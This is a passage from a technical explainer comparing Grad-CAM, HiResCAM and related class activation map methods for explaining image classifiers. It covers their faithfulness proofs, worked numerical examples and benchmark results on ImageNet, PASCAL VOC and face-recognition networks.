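Removing the ReLU does more damage than any other change to the map itself. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to confusion between classes that appear in the same image. Rescaling may also contribute. Cells with zero or negative values can't pass a threshold of 15% of the maximum, but some can if the software first rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. In a map with values of −2, 0 and 4, rescaling raises the 0 to 0.33, which puts that cell inside the box.

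Taking absolute values made the boxes slightly better, even though it erases the difference between features that raise the score and features that lower it. This result reflects the benchmark more than the method. Selvaraju and colleagues note that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class of object, so the test hardly penalises a map that fails to separate classes. They kept the signs, partly because the maps looked worse without them.

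Grad-CAM also helped train a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. An existing training method used CAM maps as rough starting points. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced these with Grad-CAM maps from a standard VGG-16, and the average intersection over union on the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs rose from 44.6% to 49.6%. Thin objects such as bicycles still caused failures, which the researchers attributed to the coarse grid.

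### Comparison with occlusion and with human judgements

Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by covering patches of each image and comparing the changes in the class score with each method's map. Over 2,510 PASCAL photographs, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP and 0.208 for CAM. A rank correlation of 1 means that two maps rank the regions in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

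They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. The ranking of the methods supports that, but all the correlations are low. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard. In the example with the hidden unit, covering either of the two active cells would reduce the score to zero, so occlusion would rank them equally, while Grad-CAM gives them values of 1 and 1.5.

The human studies in the Grad-CAM paper tested a combined method, Guided Grad-CAM. It starts from Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient at the image's pixels but blocks negative gradients at each ReLU. Its pictures show fine detail such as stripes and ears, but look almost the same for every class. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies such a picture by the enlarged Grad-CAM map, which removes the detail outside the highlighted region.

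In the first study, 43 online workers saw visualisations of photographs that contained two kinds of object and had to say which kind each visualisation depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right about half the time, so Guided Grad-CAM helped, but workers were still often wrong.

The second study asked 54 workers to compare AlexNet with VGG-16, the more accurate network, on images that both had classified correctly. The workers saw only the visualisations and rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. The ratings favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation, so most of the effect was present without Grad-CAM. Neither study tested the plain heat map. A visualisation that leads people to trust a network the right amount may also still misrepresent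 what the network used.

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat imperceptibly so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the two animals, and they take this as evidence of robustness. But the network now gave "boxer" a probability of about 10^−20, so a convincing map for a class is evidently no sign that the network gives that class a high probability.

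### Captions and questions

CAM can't explain a network that writes sentences, because no single linear layer connects the feature maps to the words, but Grad-CAM can, because it needs only the gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to neuraltalk2, which passes the output of a VGG-16 to a recurrent network that writes a caption word by word. They backpropagated from the log-probability of the whole caption. For a caption that mentioned a man and a pizza, the map highlighted both but not a woman standing nearby.

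To measure this, the Grad-CAM paper took captions that another model, DenseCap, had written for particular boxes in an image, and computed neuraltalk2's Grad-CAM map for each caption. The average value inside the box was 3.27 times the average outside it, compared with 2.32 times for Guided Backpropagation. A uniform map would give a ratio of 1.

Results were weaker for single words. In a test of a different captioning network on 1,000 photographs, the peak of a word's map fell on the right kind of object only 30.0% of the time.

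In visual question answering, a network receives a picture and a question and chooses from about 1,000 answers. When the question was about the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap, the Grad-CAM map highlighted the lower part for "red", the cap for "yellow", and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red". In another case, a network based on AlexNet correctly answered that a person was hitting a tennis ball, but the map did not highlight the ball. Selvaraju and colleagues infer that the network had answered from context, and warn that such a model could be risky in real use.

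Grad-CAM's maps agreed with occlusion much better for question answering than for classification. Their rank correlation with occlusion was 0.60, compared with 0.42 for Guided Backpropagation on the same task. Their correlation with records of where people looked to answer the same questions was only 0.136. This low figure is not evidence against the maps' faithfulness to the network, since the network may use different parts of the image than people do.

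### What Grad-CAM still requires

Grad-CAM needs a differentiable path from the chosen layer to the output. If a step on that path rounds a number or outputs only the name of the winning class, backpropagation can't compute a useful gradient for the layer. The layer also needs a spatial layout. A fully connected layer with 4,096 outputs has gradients, but its outputs don't correspond to positions in the image, so they can't form a heatmap.

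The gradients must also reflect how much each feature contributes to the score, which they may not do when a unit saturates. A unit saturates when its output barely responds to its input, as the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), does for large z. Suppose a score is the sum of two sigmoid units with inputs of 10 and 0. The first adds almost 1 to the score and the second adds 0.5, but their slopes are about 0.00005 and 0.25. Grad-CAM would attribute nearly all of the score to the features behind the second unit. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) gives this effect as one reason gradient-based maps often cover only part of an object.

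A sigmoid at the end of the network is less of a problem. It multiplies every gradient by the same factor, and rescaling removes that factor unless it is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

Some methods avoid gradients altogether. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting change in the network's confidence as that map's weight. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) warns that Score-CAM can emphasise strongly activated regions unrelated to the class. Eigen-CAM uses the main pattern of variation in the feature maps and ignores the class, so it may highlight whatever dominates the image.

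### A head made of PCA and a support vector machine

Some researchers with little training data replace part of a network's head with older statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses many features into a few weighted sums, called components. A support vector machine (SVM) then classifies the image by comparing those components with selected training examples, its support vectors. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (Omae and Takahashi, 2025) extends Grad-CAM to such heads.

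An SVM that separates two classes computes a decision score

a(p) = g + Σ_i β_i K(p_i, p),

where p holds the image's components, p_i is a support vector, K measures their similarity, and g and β_i are fitted numbers. The predicted class is the sign of a(p). The sign function is flat except for a jump at zero, so it has no useful gradient. Omae and Takahashi start from a(p) instead, much as ordinary Grad-CAM starts from the score before softmax.

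They say that Grad-CAM cannot be applied directly to these heads, but the obstacle is mostly practical. As they acknowledge, automatic differentiation would give the same gradients if someone rebuilt the PCA and SVM in a deep learning framework. Their formulas avoid that rebuilding by using the fitted parameters from a standard statistics library.

The choice of K also affects the map. With a linear K, the SVM's slopes are the same for every image. PCA is linear too, so the two steps together act like one fixed linear layer. The common alternative is the radial basis function, K = e^(−γd²), where d is the distance between p and p_i and γ is a setting. Its slope has size 2γd·e^(−γd²), which is zero at d = 0, largest at d = 1/√(2γ), and close to zero when d is large.

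With γ = 1, a support vector identical to the image has the maximum similarity of 1 and a slope of 0. It therefore affects the decision score more than any other support vector of equal weight, but does not affect the map. At a distance of 0.71, the similarity is only 0.61, but the slope reaches its maximum of 0.86. This clearly shows the limitation of partial linearisation, because Grad-CAM's weights reflect how quickly the score would change, not how much each part contributed to it.

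Omae and Takahashi also drew maps for individual PCA components. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so they kept two maps for each, one for regions that raise its value and one for regions that lower it. In a network that told cats from dogs, cats' faces raised the first component and dogs' faces lowered it. On four other datasets, one of the first component's two maps was nearly empty, and they left it out of the evaluation.

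To evaluate the rest, Omae and Takahashi restored or removed parts of each test image in the order given by the map and tracked the output. For the linear SVM on cats and dogs, the average score was 0.821 when they restored the marked regions first, compared with 0.588 for a random order. When they removed those regions first, the average was 0.470, compared with 0.622 for a random order. The SVM maps beat a random order in both tests on all six datasets, though a random order is easy to beat. For the PCA maps, removing the marked regions first was no better than random on chest X-rays or on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Omae and Takahashi suggest that the marked regions were enough to produce the component's value, but that other regions could produce it too.

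## What is lost when gradients are averaged over the image

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the mean of the class score's gradients over the map's cells. With a CAM head, the gradient is the same in every cell, so averaging loses nothing. If the head flattens the feature maps instead, each cell has its own gradient, and the mean can be far from the gradients in the cells where the map is active.

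The two feature maps from the earlier example, A1 = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and A2 = [[0, 0], [0, 2]], can illustrate this. Suppose a flattened head has the weights [[0, 4], [4, 4]] for channel 1 and [[0, 0], [0, 3]] for channel 2. Channel 1 is active only in the top left cell, where its weight is 0, so it adds nothing to the class score. Channel 2 adds 2 × 3 = 6 from the bottom right cell, so the total score is 6 and comes entirely from that cell.

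The slopes are equal to the weights, and their means are 3 for channel 1 and 0.75 for channel 2. Grad-CAM's map is therefore

3 × [[4, 0], [0, 0]] + 0.75 × [[0, 0], [0, 2]] = [[12, 0], [0, 1.5]].

The hottest cell is the top left, which has no effect on the score. The network would still output 6 whether the activation there was 0 or 400.

At each cell, Grad-CAM's error is Σ_k (α_k − g_k(x, y)) f_k(x, y), the difference between each channel's mean slope and its slope at that cell, multiplied by the channel's activation there and summed over channels. In the top left cell, channel 1 has a mean slope of 3, a slope of 0 and an activation of 4, which gives an error of 12. The error is zero if each channel has the same slope at every cell, and large if a channel is strongly active where its slope is far from its mean.

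Averaging can also turn evidence against a class into evidence for it. Suppose a channel has two cells, both with an activation of 2, and the head gives them weights of 3 and −1. Their contributions are 6 and −2, but the mean weight is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a value of 2. Draelos and Carin point out that each channel's part of the map must have the same pattern as its feature map, or that pattern with every sign reversed. Since feature maps are normally non-negative after a ReLU, each channel counts in Grad-CAM as evidence for the class everywhere or against it everywhere.

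### HiResCAM gives each cell its own weight

Draelos and Carin propose a method called HiResCAM, which leaves out the averaging. It uses element-wise weighting, multiplying each cell of a feature map by its own slope, and then adds up the channels:

H(x, y) = Σ_k g_k(x, y) f_k(x, y).

In the example, this gives [[0, 0], [0, 6]], which is where the score came from.

The proof that HiResCAM is exact for a head with one linear layer is short. Such a head computes

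s = b + Σ_{x,y} Σ_k w_k(x, y) f_k(x, y),

with a separate weight for each cell of each channel. The slope of s with respect to f_k(x, y) is w_k(x, y), so HiResCAM's value at a cell is Σ_k w_k(x, y) f_k(x, y). This is the inner sum in the formula for the score. The values of the map therefore add up to s − b, and setting all the features in one cell to zero lowers the score by exactly that cell's value, whatever the other cells contain.

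With a CAM head, such as a standard ResNet's, w_k(x, y) is w_k/N in every cell, so HiResCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM.

Draelos and Carin compare HiResCAM to reading a linear regression. The coefficients describe how the model treats each input in general, while each coefficient multiplied by its input's value gives that input's contribution to a particular prediction. HiResCAM shows these contributions for the features in the last convolutional layer. It needs no more computation than Grad-CAM, and with a single linear layer it needs no backward pass, because the gradients are weights that the software can read directly.

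Applying HiResCAM's formula to the image's pixels gives an older method, Gradient × Input. Its maps look so noisy that in practice they hardly differ between classes. HiResCAM's usefulness therefore depends on the layer as well as the formula.

### The proof stops at hidden layers

If the head has a hidden layer with ReLUs, HiResCAM's values may not equal the cells' contributions. Like Grad-CAM, it relies on slopes that hold only until a ReLU switches on or off. It can even assign zero to cells that matter. For example, suppose a head computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − c), where a and c are the values of two cells and both equal 1. The score is 1, but the ReLU is off, so both slopes are 0 and the map is blank, even though removing both cells would lower the score to 0.

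HiResCAM still offers a weaker guarantee when the head has more than one layer. If no path connects a cell to the score, the gradient there is 0, so HiResCAM gives the cell a value of 0. Grad-CAM does not guarantee this, because it computes its weights from the whole feature map. For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a network with the CAM head or HiResCAM on a network whose head is a single linear layer. They know of no gradient-based method that is provably faithful for every type of network and also gives clearly different maps for different classes.

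### Tests on a ResNet and a DenseNet with flattened heads

To compare the two methods on real photographs, Draelos and Carin took the convolutional layers of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, pretrained on ImageNet. To each they added a convolutional layer with 512 channels and a single linear layer, with no pooling between them. They trained both networks on 7,087 images with whole-image labels for the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2012. The validation set has 1,449 images and 2,148 hand-drawn object regions.

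They first measured the distance between each map and the true contributions of the cells. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class, as the proof implies, because its map is itself the reference. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes on the ResNet, and from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for aeroplanes on the DenseNet. The maps clearly differ, but it is hard to judge how serious these errors are without a baseline, such as the distance between two unrelated maps.

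Draelos and Carin's second measurement was how much each map overlapped the labelled objects. They turned each map into a region using the threshold that gave the best result for that combination of method, class and network. The table shows the mean intersection over union, in percent, and the number of classes in which each method did better.

| Network with flattened head | Grad-CAM overlap | HiResCAM overlap | Classes where Grad-CAM was higher | Classes where HiResCAM was higher | Ties |
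|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 31.8 | 29.1 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 29.4 | 28.9 | 11 | 9 | 0 |

Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the objects better than HiResCAM's, although Grad-CAM is the less faithful method. Its lead on the ResNet was largest for sofas (36.3% against 28.3%), cars (34.1% against 27.8%) and people (29.4% against 23.5%). On the DenseNet the two methods were nearly tied overall, but HiResCAM had a clear lead for birds (31.4% against 25.4%).

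Draelos and Carin also had 42 online workers compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the ResNet for 250 combinations of image and class, without telling them which method had produced which. Five workers answered each question. The workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, better focused on the object in 18, and smoother or rounder in all 20. Potted plants were an exception on both size and focus. For that class, workers judged HiResCAM's highlight to be bigger 68% of the time and Grad-CAM's 22%.

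### Why a less faithful map can overlap the object better

A classifier often relies on a small part of an object, such as a dog's face. Suppose one channel responds to fur over the whole dog, but the head weights that channel heavily only in the cells around the face. HiResCAM marks the face, while Grad-CAM averages the weights over the image and applies the average wherever there is fur, so it marks the whole dog. If the dog covers four cells and the face covers two, HiResCAM's intersection over union with the dog is 2/4, or 50%. Grad-CAM could also mark one background cell and still score 4/5, or 80%.

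Draelos and Carin hypothesize much the same explanation. They traced the calculation for one photograph and found that Grad-CAM gave more weight to a few feature maps that happened to cover more of the object. The workers' judgements of size also fit this explanation. When a channel also responds to things outside the object, the same spreading should reduce the overlap, so Grad-CAM's advantage need not hold for every class or network.

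This spreading is useful for outlining objects from whole-image labels but harmful for checking whether the classifier used the right evidence. Draelos and Carin also drew both maps for AxialNet, a network that looks for abnormalities in chest CT scans. In two examples with lung findings, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the body wall and the heart. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps could have rejected the network for a fault it did not have. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

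If the method is faithful, the overlap between the map and the object depends on what the classifier used. Draelos and Carin take HiResCAM's low scores as a sign that both networks made some use of background and of other objects. That is plausible, but a map that marked only a dog's face, and no background, would also score low, so the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Other ways to choose one weight per channel

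Several later methods keep Grad-CAM's formula, a weighted sum of feature maps, and change how they choose the weights:

- Grad-CAM++ ignores negative slopes and takes a weighted average of the positive ones, using second and third derivatives to decide how much each cell counts.
- XGrad-CAM also takes a weighted average of the slopes, but each cell counts in proportion to its activation.
- Score-CAM, which masks the image with each feature map, bases the weight on how much the class score for the masked image exceeds the score for a black image.
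- Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the fraction of the class score that is lost as the weight.

In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue against using gradients, partly because of averaging. They masked an image with three feature maps that Grad-CAM had weighted 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The map with the largest weight raised the class score the least. They suggest that vanishing gradients and the averaging of gradients may both be responsible. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) also present *Ablation-CAM* as a response to criticism of gradients.

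Two of these methods do better than Grad-CAM on the flattened-head example. XGrad-CAM gives channel 1 a weight of 0, because the channel's only active cell has a slope of 0, and gives channel 2 a weight of 3. Its map is [[0, 0], [0, 6]], the correct answer. In Ablation-CAM, removing channel 1 doesn't change the score and removing channel 2 reduces it to 0, so the weights are 0 and 1. Its map, [[0, 0], [0, 2]], also marks the right cell.

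XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM succeed because each channel is active in only one cell. Suppose channel 2 is also active in the top left cell, so that A2 = [[2, 0], [0, 2]]. The head still gives the channel a weight of 0 there, so the whole score of 6 still comes from the bottom right. XGrad-CAM's weight for channel 2 becomes 1.5, the average of 0 and 3, and its map is [[3, 0], [0, 3]]. Ablation-CAM's map is [[2, 0], [0, 2]]. Both methods credit the two cells equally, even though the bottom right cell produced the entire score. HiResCAM still gives [[0, 0], [0, 6]].

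No other weight for channel 2 would help, because the same weight multiplies both cells and their activations are equal, so the channel must contribute equally to the map at both. XGrad-CAM's values add up to the score in this example, so a map can have the correct total but the wrong values in individual cells. A negative weight on another channel might happen to cancel the error in one cell.

When its feature maps come after a ReLU, Score-CAM also cannot show that a region counts against a class. Wang and colleagues pass its weights through a softmax, which makes every weight positive, so the finished map is positive wherever any channel is active. The map can show only that one region has weaker evidence for the class than another.

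On VGG-16, Wang and colleagues kept only the half of each image that a method's map marked as most important and measured the fall in the network's confidence. Over 2,000 ImageNet images, the average drop was 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. Confidence rose in 30.6% of the images with Score-CAM's mask and in 19.6% with Grad-CAM's. Score-CAM evidently finds regions that give a high class score on their own. But it also chooses its weights by masking the image and checking the score, so the test closely resembles the method. Neither establishes what each region contributed when the whole image was present.

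Element-wise weighting does not guarantee exactness either. *MetaCAM* (Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) describes a software variant that multiplies each cell by its own slope but applies a ReLU before summing the channels. If two channels contribute 6 and −5 at the same cell, the true total is 1, but this variant gives 6. LayerCAM, used mainly at earlier layers, also keeps only the positive slopes.

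### A theorem about maps of disconnected regions

The strongest test of a heat map uses a network known in advance to ignore certain regions of the image. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built such networks by setting some of the head's weights to zero, first in a small model that they could analyse mathematically.

The model has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max pooling and a flattened head with a single linear layer. All the head's weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are zero, so the lower half of the image cannot affect the output, apart from a narrow border. The filters and the remaining weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, as in a network before training. If V is greater than 20, the expected value of Grad-CAM's map at any cell satisfies

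E[L(x, y)] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) · √(N′/16π) · (τ²/N) · ‖m‖.

Here N is the number of cells before pooling, N′ is the number after pooling, and m is the patch of the image that the cell responds to. The length ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch, so it is zero only if the patch is completely black.

The bound does not depend on whether the cell lies in the upper or lower half. On average, Grad-CAM therefore highlights any patch that isn't black, even one that isn't connected to the output. HiResCAM gives 0 in the disconnected cells because their gradients are 0.

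This result depends on the final ReLU. The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so a cell's value averages zero before the ReLU. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which makes the average positive. In any one random network, a given disconnected cell is therefore about as likely to be blank as highlighted. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM can highlight disconnected cells, but not that it highlights all of them in every network.

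Taimeskhanov and colleagues name their focus on untrained networks as the main limitation. They cite work showing that some networks stay close to their starting weights during training, but they did not rely on this and also trained a full-size network. The theorem also covers only a single convolutional layer, and they left extending it to residual networks for future work. They remark that a single linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet, but standard ResNets put global average pooling before that layer, which the theorem's flattened head lacks.

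### A VGG with no access to the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16 so that its last feature maps were 14 by 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they kept the weights for the bottom nine rows at zero throughout training, so only the top five rows could affect the output.

Those five rows respond to much more than the top of the image, because each convolution combines neighbouring cells. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the connections back to the pixels and found that only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still classified ImageNet photographs fairly well, with a top-1 accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeros.

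They made two sets of 100 test images, each with an animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the disconnected strip. The first set, STACK-MIX, joins the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom strip of another. The second, STACK-GEN, contains AI-generated pictures of one animal on top of another.

To measure how much of a map lay in the strip, they took the square root of the sum of its squared values there and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. The table gives the average ratio in percent. Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights whose map, used as a mask, gives the highest class score.

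| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Each ratio is the square root of the strip's share of the map's summed squared values, not its share of the highlighted area. Grad-CAM's ratio of 22.7% therefore means that the strip holds about 5% of that sum. This error is smaller than the figure may suggest, but the correct value is zero. Eigen-CAM did about as badly as a uniform map, which would score about 49% because the strip covers 24% of the map. Eigen-CAM uses no information from the head, so its map cannot reflect the head's zero weights.

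XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which got the first flattened-head example right, did about as well as Grad-CAM here. The test images resemble the second example, in which a channel is active in two places and the head uses only one. A channel that responds to fur is active for both animals, and its weight applies to both. Pictures with two animals of the same kind are close to a worst case for channel-wide weights, so the errors in ordinary photographs may well be smaller.

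In another respect, the measure is lenient. It counts only what Grad-CAM draws over the strip of pixels with no route to the output. The head also gives zero weight to the cells above that strip, up to the fifth row from the top, so anything drawn there is just as mistaken at the level of the feature maps.

HiResCAM has a problem despite its perfect score, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge. The slopes are zero in the bottom nine rows of cells, so the enlarged map is blank over 61% of the image. Only 24% of the image is disconnected, and the other 37% can still affect the network's score through the cells in the top five rows. HiResCAM correctly shows that the head does not use the lower cells, but a viewer would be wrong to conclude that the network had ignored the whole blank area of the picture.

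This VGG also has three fully connected layers, so the proof of HiResCAM's exactness does not apply to it. The zeros in the table follow from the weaker guarantee about disconnected cells and do not show that HiResCAM divided the score correctly among the connected cells.

### Combining several maps

Some recent methods combine maps from existing methods instead of looking for better weights. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) combines Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, on the reasoning that Grad-CAM's maps are precise but incomplete, while Score-CAM's cover more of the object but are too smooth.

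Fusion-CAM first sets the lowest 10% of Grad-CAM's values to zero. It then masks the image with each map, measures how far the class score rises above that for a black image, and uses the results to weight the two maps in a sum. In the last step, it compares this sum with the Score-CAM map at each pixel, after weighting both again. If the two values are L₁ and L₂, their similarity is S = 1 − |L₁ − L₂|, and the final value is

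S · max(L₁, L₂) + (1 − S) · (L₁ + L₂)/2.

Values of 0.8 and 0.6 have a similarity of 0.8 and give 0.78, close to the higher value. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 have a similarity of 0.2 and give 0.58, closer to their average of 0.5.

On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, masking the image with each method's map lowered the network's confidence by an average of 13.3% for Fusion-CAM, 20.1% for Score-CAM and 26.3% for Grad-CAM. Broad maps do well on this measure, since a map with the value 1 everywhere would leave the image unchanged and cause no drop. Grad-CAM did better than Fusion-CAM in a test that removed the most important pixels first (18.2 against 19.3, where lower is better), but Fusion-CAM did better when the test added pixels instead (67.1 against 61.2). Fusion-CAM took 4.2 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM, mostly because it uses Score-CAM, which needs a separate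 run of the network for every channel.

Combining the maps can't fix the defect of channel-wide weights, whatever these scores show about coverage. The final value is at least the average of L₁ and L₂, so if both maps highlight a cell that the head does not use, the combined map highlights it too.

Kaczmarek and colleagues combine up to 11 methods by adding their maps and keeping the pixels with the highest totals, hoping to limit the influence of any method that fails on a particular image. They evaluate maps by blurring the most and least important pixels in turn and comparing the changes in the network's confidence. In one example, the combined map scored 0.393, while the individual methods scored between −0.101 and 0.172. However, they try several cut-offs for the combined map and keep the one that scores best on this same measure.

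Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it appears. Five of the 11 methods, including Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, multiply each feature map by a single weight. In the masked VGG, all five assigned some importance to the disconnected strip, so their agreement would have made a wrong explanation look more certain.

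## The last layer of a residual network, where the head decides whether the map is exact

Grad-CAM averages the gradients in each channel to get a single weight, which loses information when the head has a separate weight for every cell. A standard ResNet's head has only one weight per channel, so the averaging changes nothing. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last layer of such a network, up to a constant factor. With the gradient methods' scaling, the map's cells add up to the class score minus the constant b.

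### Why the three methods agree

On ResNet-50, the class score has the same slope with respect to all 49 cells of a channel, equal to CAM's weight for that channel divided by 49. Every value in CAM's map is therefore 49 times the corresponding value in the other two maps, and rescaling removes the difference.

The algebra starts from the final feature maps, so the residual blocks before them do not affect whether the map is exact. The same algebra applies whether the network has 18 layers or 152.

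CAM and Grad-CAM agree only if they use the same feature maps, treat negative values the same way and start from the class score. Some software starts from the softmax probability instead. The slopes are still the same at every position in a channel, but they also depend on the other classes' weights. In the earlier example with classes P and Q, CAM's map for P was [[4, 0], [0, 6]]. A Grad-CAM map computed from P's probability would be proportional to [[4, 0], [0, 4]], the difference between the two classes' maps.

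### The same scores on ImageNet

*FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) compares several explanation methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class, that all the tested networks had classified correctly. It measures how much each map overlaps with the labelled object at three thresholds, where a higher threshold keeps less of the map. It also uses Remove and Debias (ROAD), which removes the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's performance falls. A higher ROAD score means a larger fall.

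| Method | Overlap at 0.3 (%) | Overlap at 0.5 (%) | Overlap at 0.7 (%) | ROAD, 10% removed | ROAD, 30% removed | ROAD, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.76 | 23.38 | 10.24 | 0.2665 | 1.0354 | 2.2562 |
| HiResCAM | 38.76 | 23.38 | 10.24 | 0.2665 | 1.0354 | 2.2563 |
| Element-wise Grad-CAM | 40.15 | 24.40 | 10.70 | 0.2518 | 0.9749 | 2.1243 |

The scores for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are identical except for the last digit of one. Zhang and Günther tested three ResNets, a VGG19 and a ConvNeXt-Tiny, but do not say which network produced these scores. The close match suggests a network with global average pooling, because VGG19's head gives each cell its own gradient and the two maps would normally differ.

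The third row may look surprising, since HiResCAM is also element-wise, but Zhang and Günther probably used the software variant mentioned earlier, which applies a ReLU before summing the channels. pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction*, the guide to a widely used library, lists that variant under almost the same name. The variant's map can differ from HiResCAM's even on a ResNet. The element-wise map overlapped the objects slightly better, but removing the pixels it marked did less damage.

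### Face-recognition ResNets flatten their feature maps

A face-recognition network checks whether two photographs show the same person, including people who were not in its training data. It turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the face, and compares the embeddings. Zhang and Günther tested IResNet18, IResNet50 and IResNet101, which are residual networks that flatten the last feature maps instead of pooling them. Each cell in those maps has its own weights, so Grad-CAM loses information when it averages the gradients across cells.

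Zhang and Günther evaluated the maps by deletion and insertion. For deletion, they ranked the pixels of one photograph in each pair by the map, removed the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on, and left the other photograph unchanged. At each step, they recorded how often the network still judged the pairs correctly. The score is the normalised area under the resulting curve, roughly the average accuracy over all the steps. A low score is better, because removing the pixels that matter should quickly cause errors. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high score is better.

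The table gives the results for IResNet101.

| Photographs | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, element-wise | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, element-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face with sunglasses | 72.62 | 60.44 | 77.89 | 90.09 |
| Face with scarf | 69.48 | 59.12 | 80.50 | 90.80 |
| Surveillance camera, close range | 71.27 | 60.57 | 75.40 | 87.17 |
| Two frontal faces | 86.41 | 70.17 | 91.94 | 96.70 |
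| Frontal and profile face | 74.91 | 59.26 | 85.21 | 94.36 |

The element-wise version did better on both measures in all eight of Zhang and Günther's tests, which covered three networks. Zhang and Günther attribute Grad-CAM's poor maps to averaging the gradients, which assumes a pooling step that these networks lack.

The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of averaging if the element-wise version also discards negative contributions. But discarding them is unlikely to explain such a large improvement on faces, because on ImageNet, where averaging should make no difference, the element-wise version had slightly lower removal scores than Grad-CAM. A more general weakness is that deletion and insertion feed the network unnatural images. Zhang and Günther note that covering parts of a picture can create sharp edges that the network may treat as features.

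### Comparing two embeddings

Face-recognition networks usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhu, Yang and Chen, 2019) shows that dividing by the lengths can spoil a Grad-CAM map.

When a network compares two photographs, one can be held fixed. If a single linear layer produces the other's embedding, the dot product of the two embeddings is a weighted sum of the values in that photograph's feature maps. It can therefore be split exactly among the cells, as a class score can with a flattened head. The cosine similarity can't be split this way because it also divides by the embedding's length, which depends on all the cells together.

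For example, suppose two cells contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the first photograph's embedding, making it (1, 1), and the second photograph's embedding is (1, 0). The dot product is 1, and all of it comes from the first cell. The cosine is 0.71, but HiResCAM applied to the cosine gives the cells 0.35 and −0.35, which add up to 0. The values always add up to 0 when the linear layer has no constant term, because making an embedding longer without changing its direction leaves the cosine unchanged. They therefore don't divide the similarity between the cells, though the −0.35 is still informative, since removing the second cell would raise the cosine to 1.

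Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on a network that matches photographs of birds. They drew a box around the highlighted region and counted it as correct if its intersection over union with the labelled box exceeded 0.5. At the best threshold for each method, Grad-CAM was correct for 16.7% of the images when it started from the cosine and 48.3% when it started from the dot product. Their exact decomposition, which also avoids averaging, reached 50.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out the normalisation. This network used max pooling, and the contributions of the two changes could differ for a flattened head. The test also measures localisation rather than faithfulness.

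### Hidden layers after pooling

Some networks apply several layers after pooling their feature maps. *Towards Fine-grained Visual Representations by Combining Contrastive Learning with Image Reconstruction* (2021) describes how SimCLR, a method for training image encoders without labels, puts a "projection head" of fully connected layers after global average pooling.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM still agree on such a network. The layers after the pooling receive only each channel's mean, and every cell affects that mean equally, so all the cells in a channel have the same slope. But the shared map may no longer add up to the score. In the earlier example with a hidden unit, both methods give [[1, 0], [0, 1.5]], which adds up to 2.5, while the score is 0.5. Agreement between the two methods suggests that the head begins with average pooling, but it doesn't show that the map is exact.

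Zhu and colleagues describe a way to account for the missing amount. For a given image, the layers after the pooling act as one linear layer plus a constant. In the example, the map's total is 2.5 and the constant is −2, which gives the score of 0.5. This constant changes with the image because a unit that switches off no longer contributes to it, whereas a CAM head has the same constant for every image. Two maps with the same total can therefore correspond to different scores.

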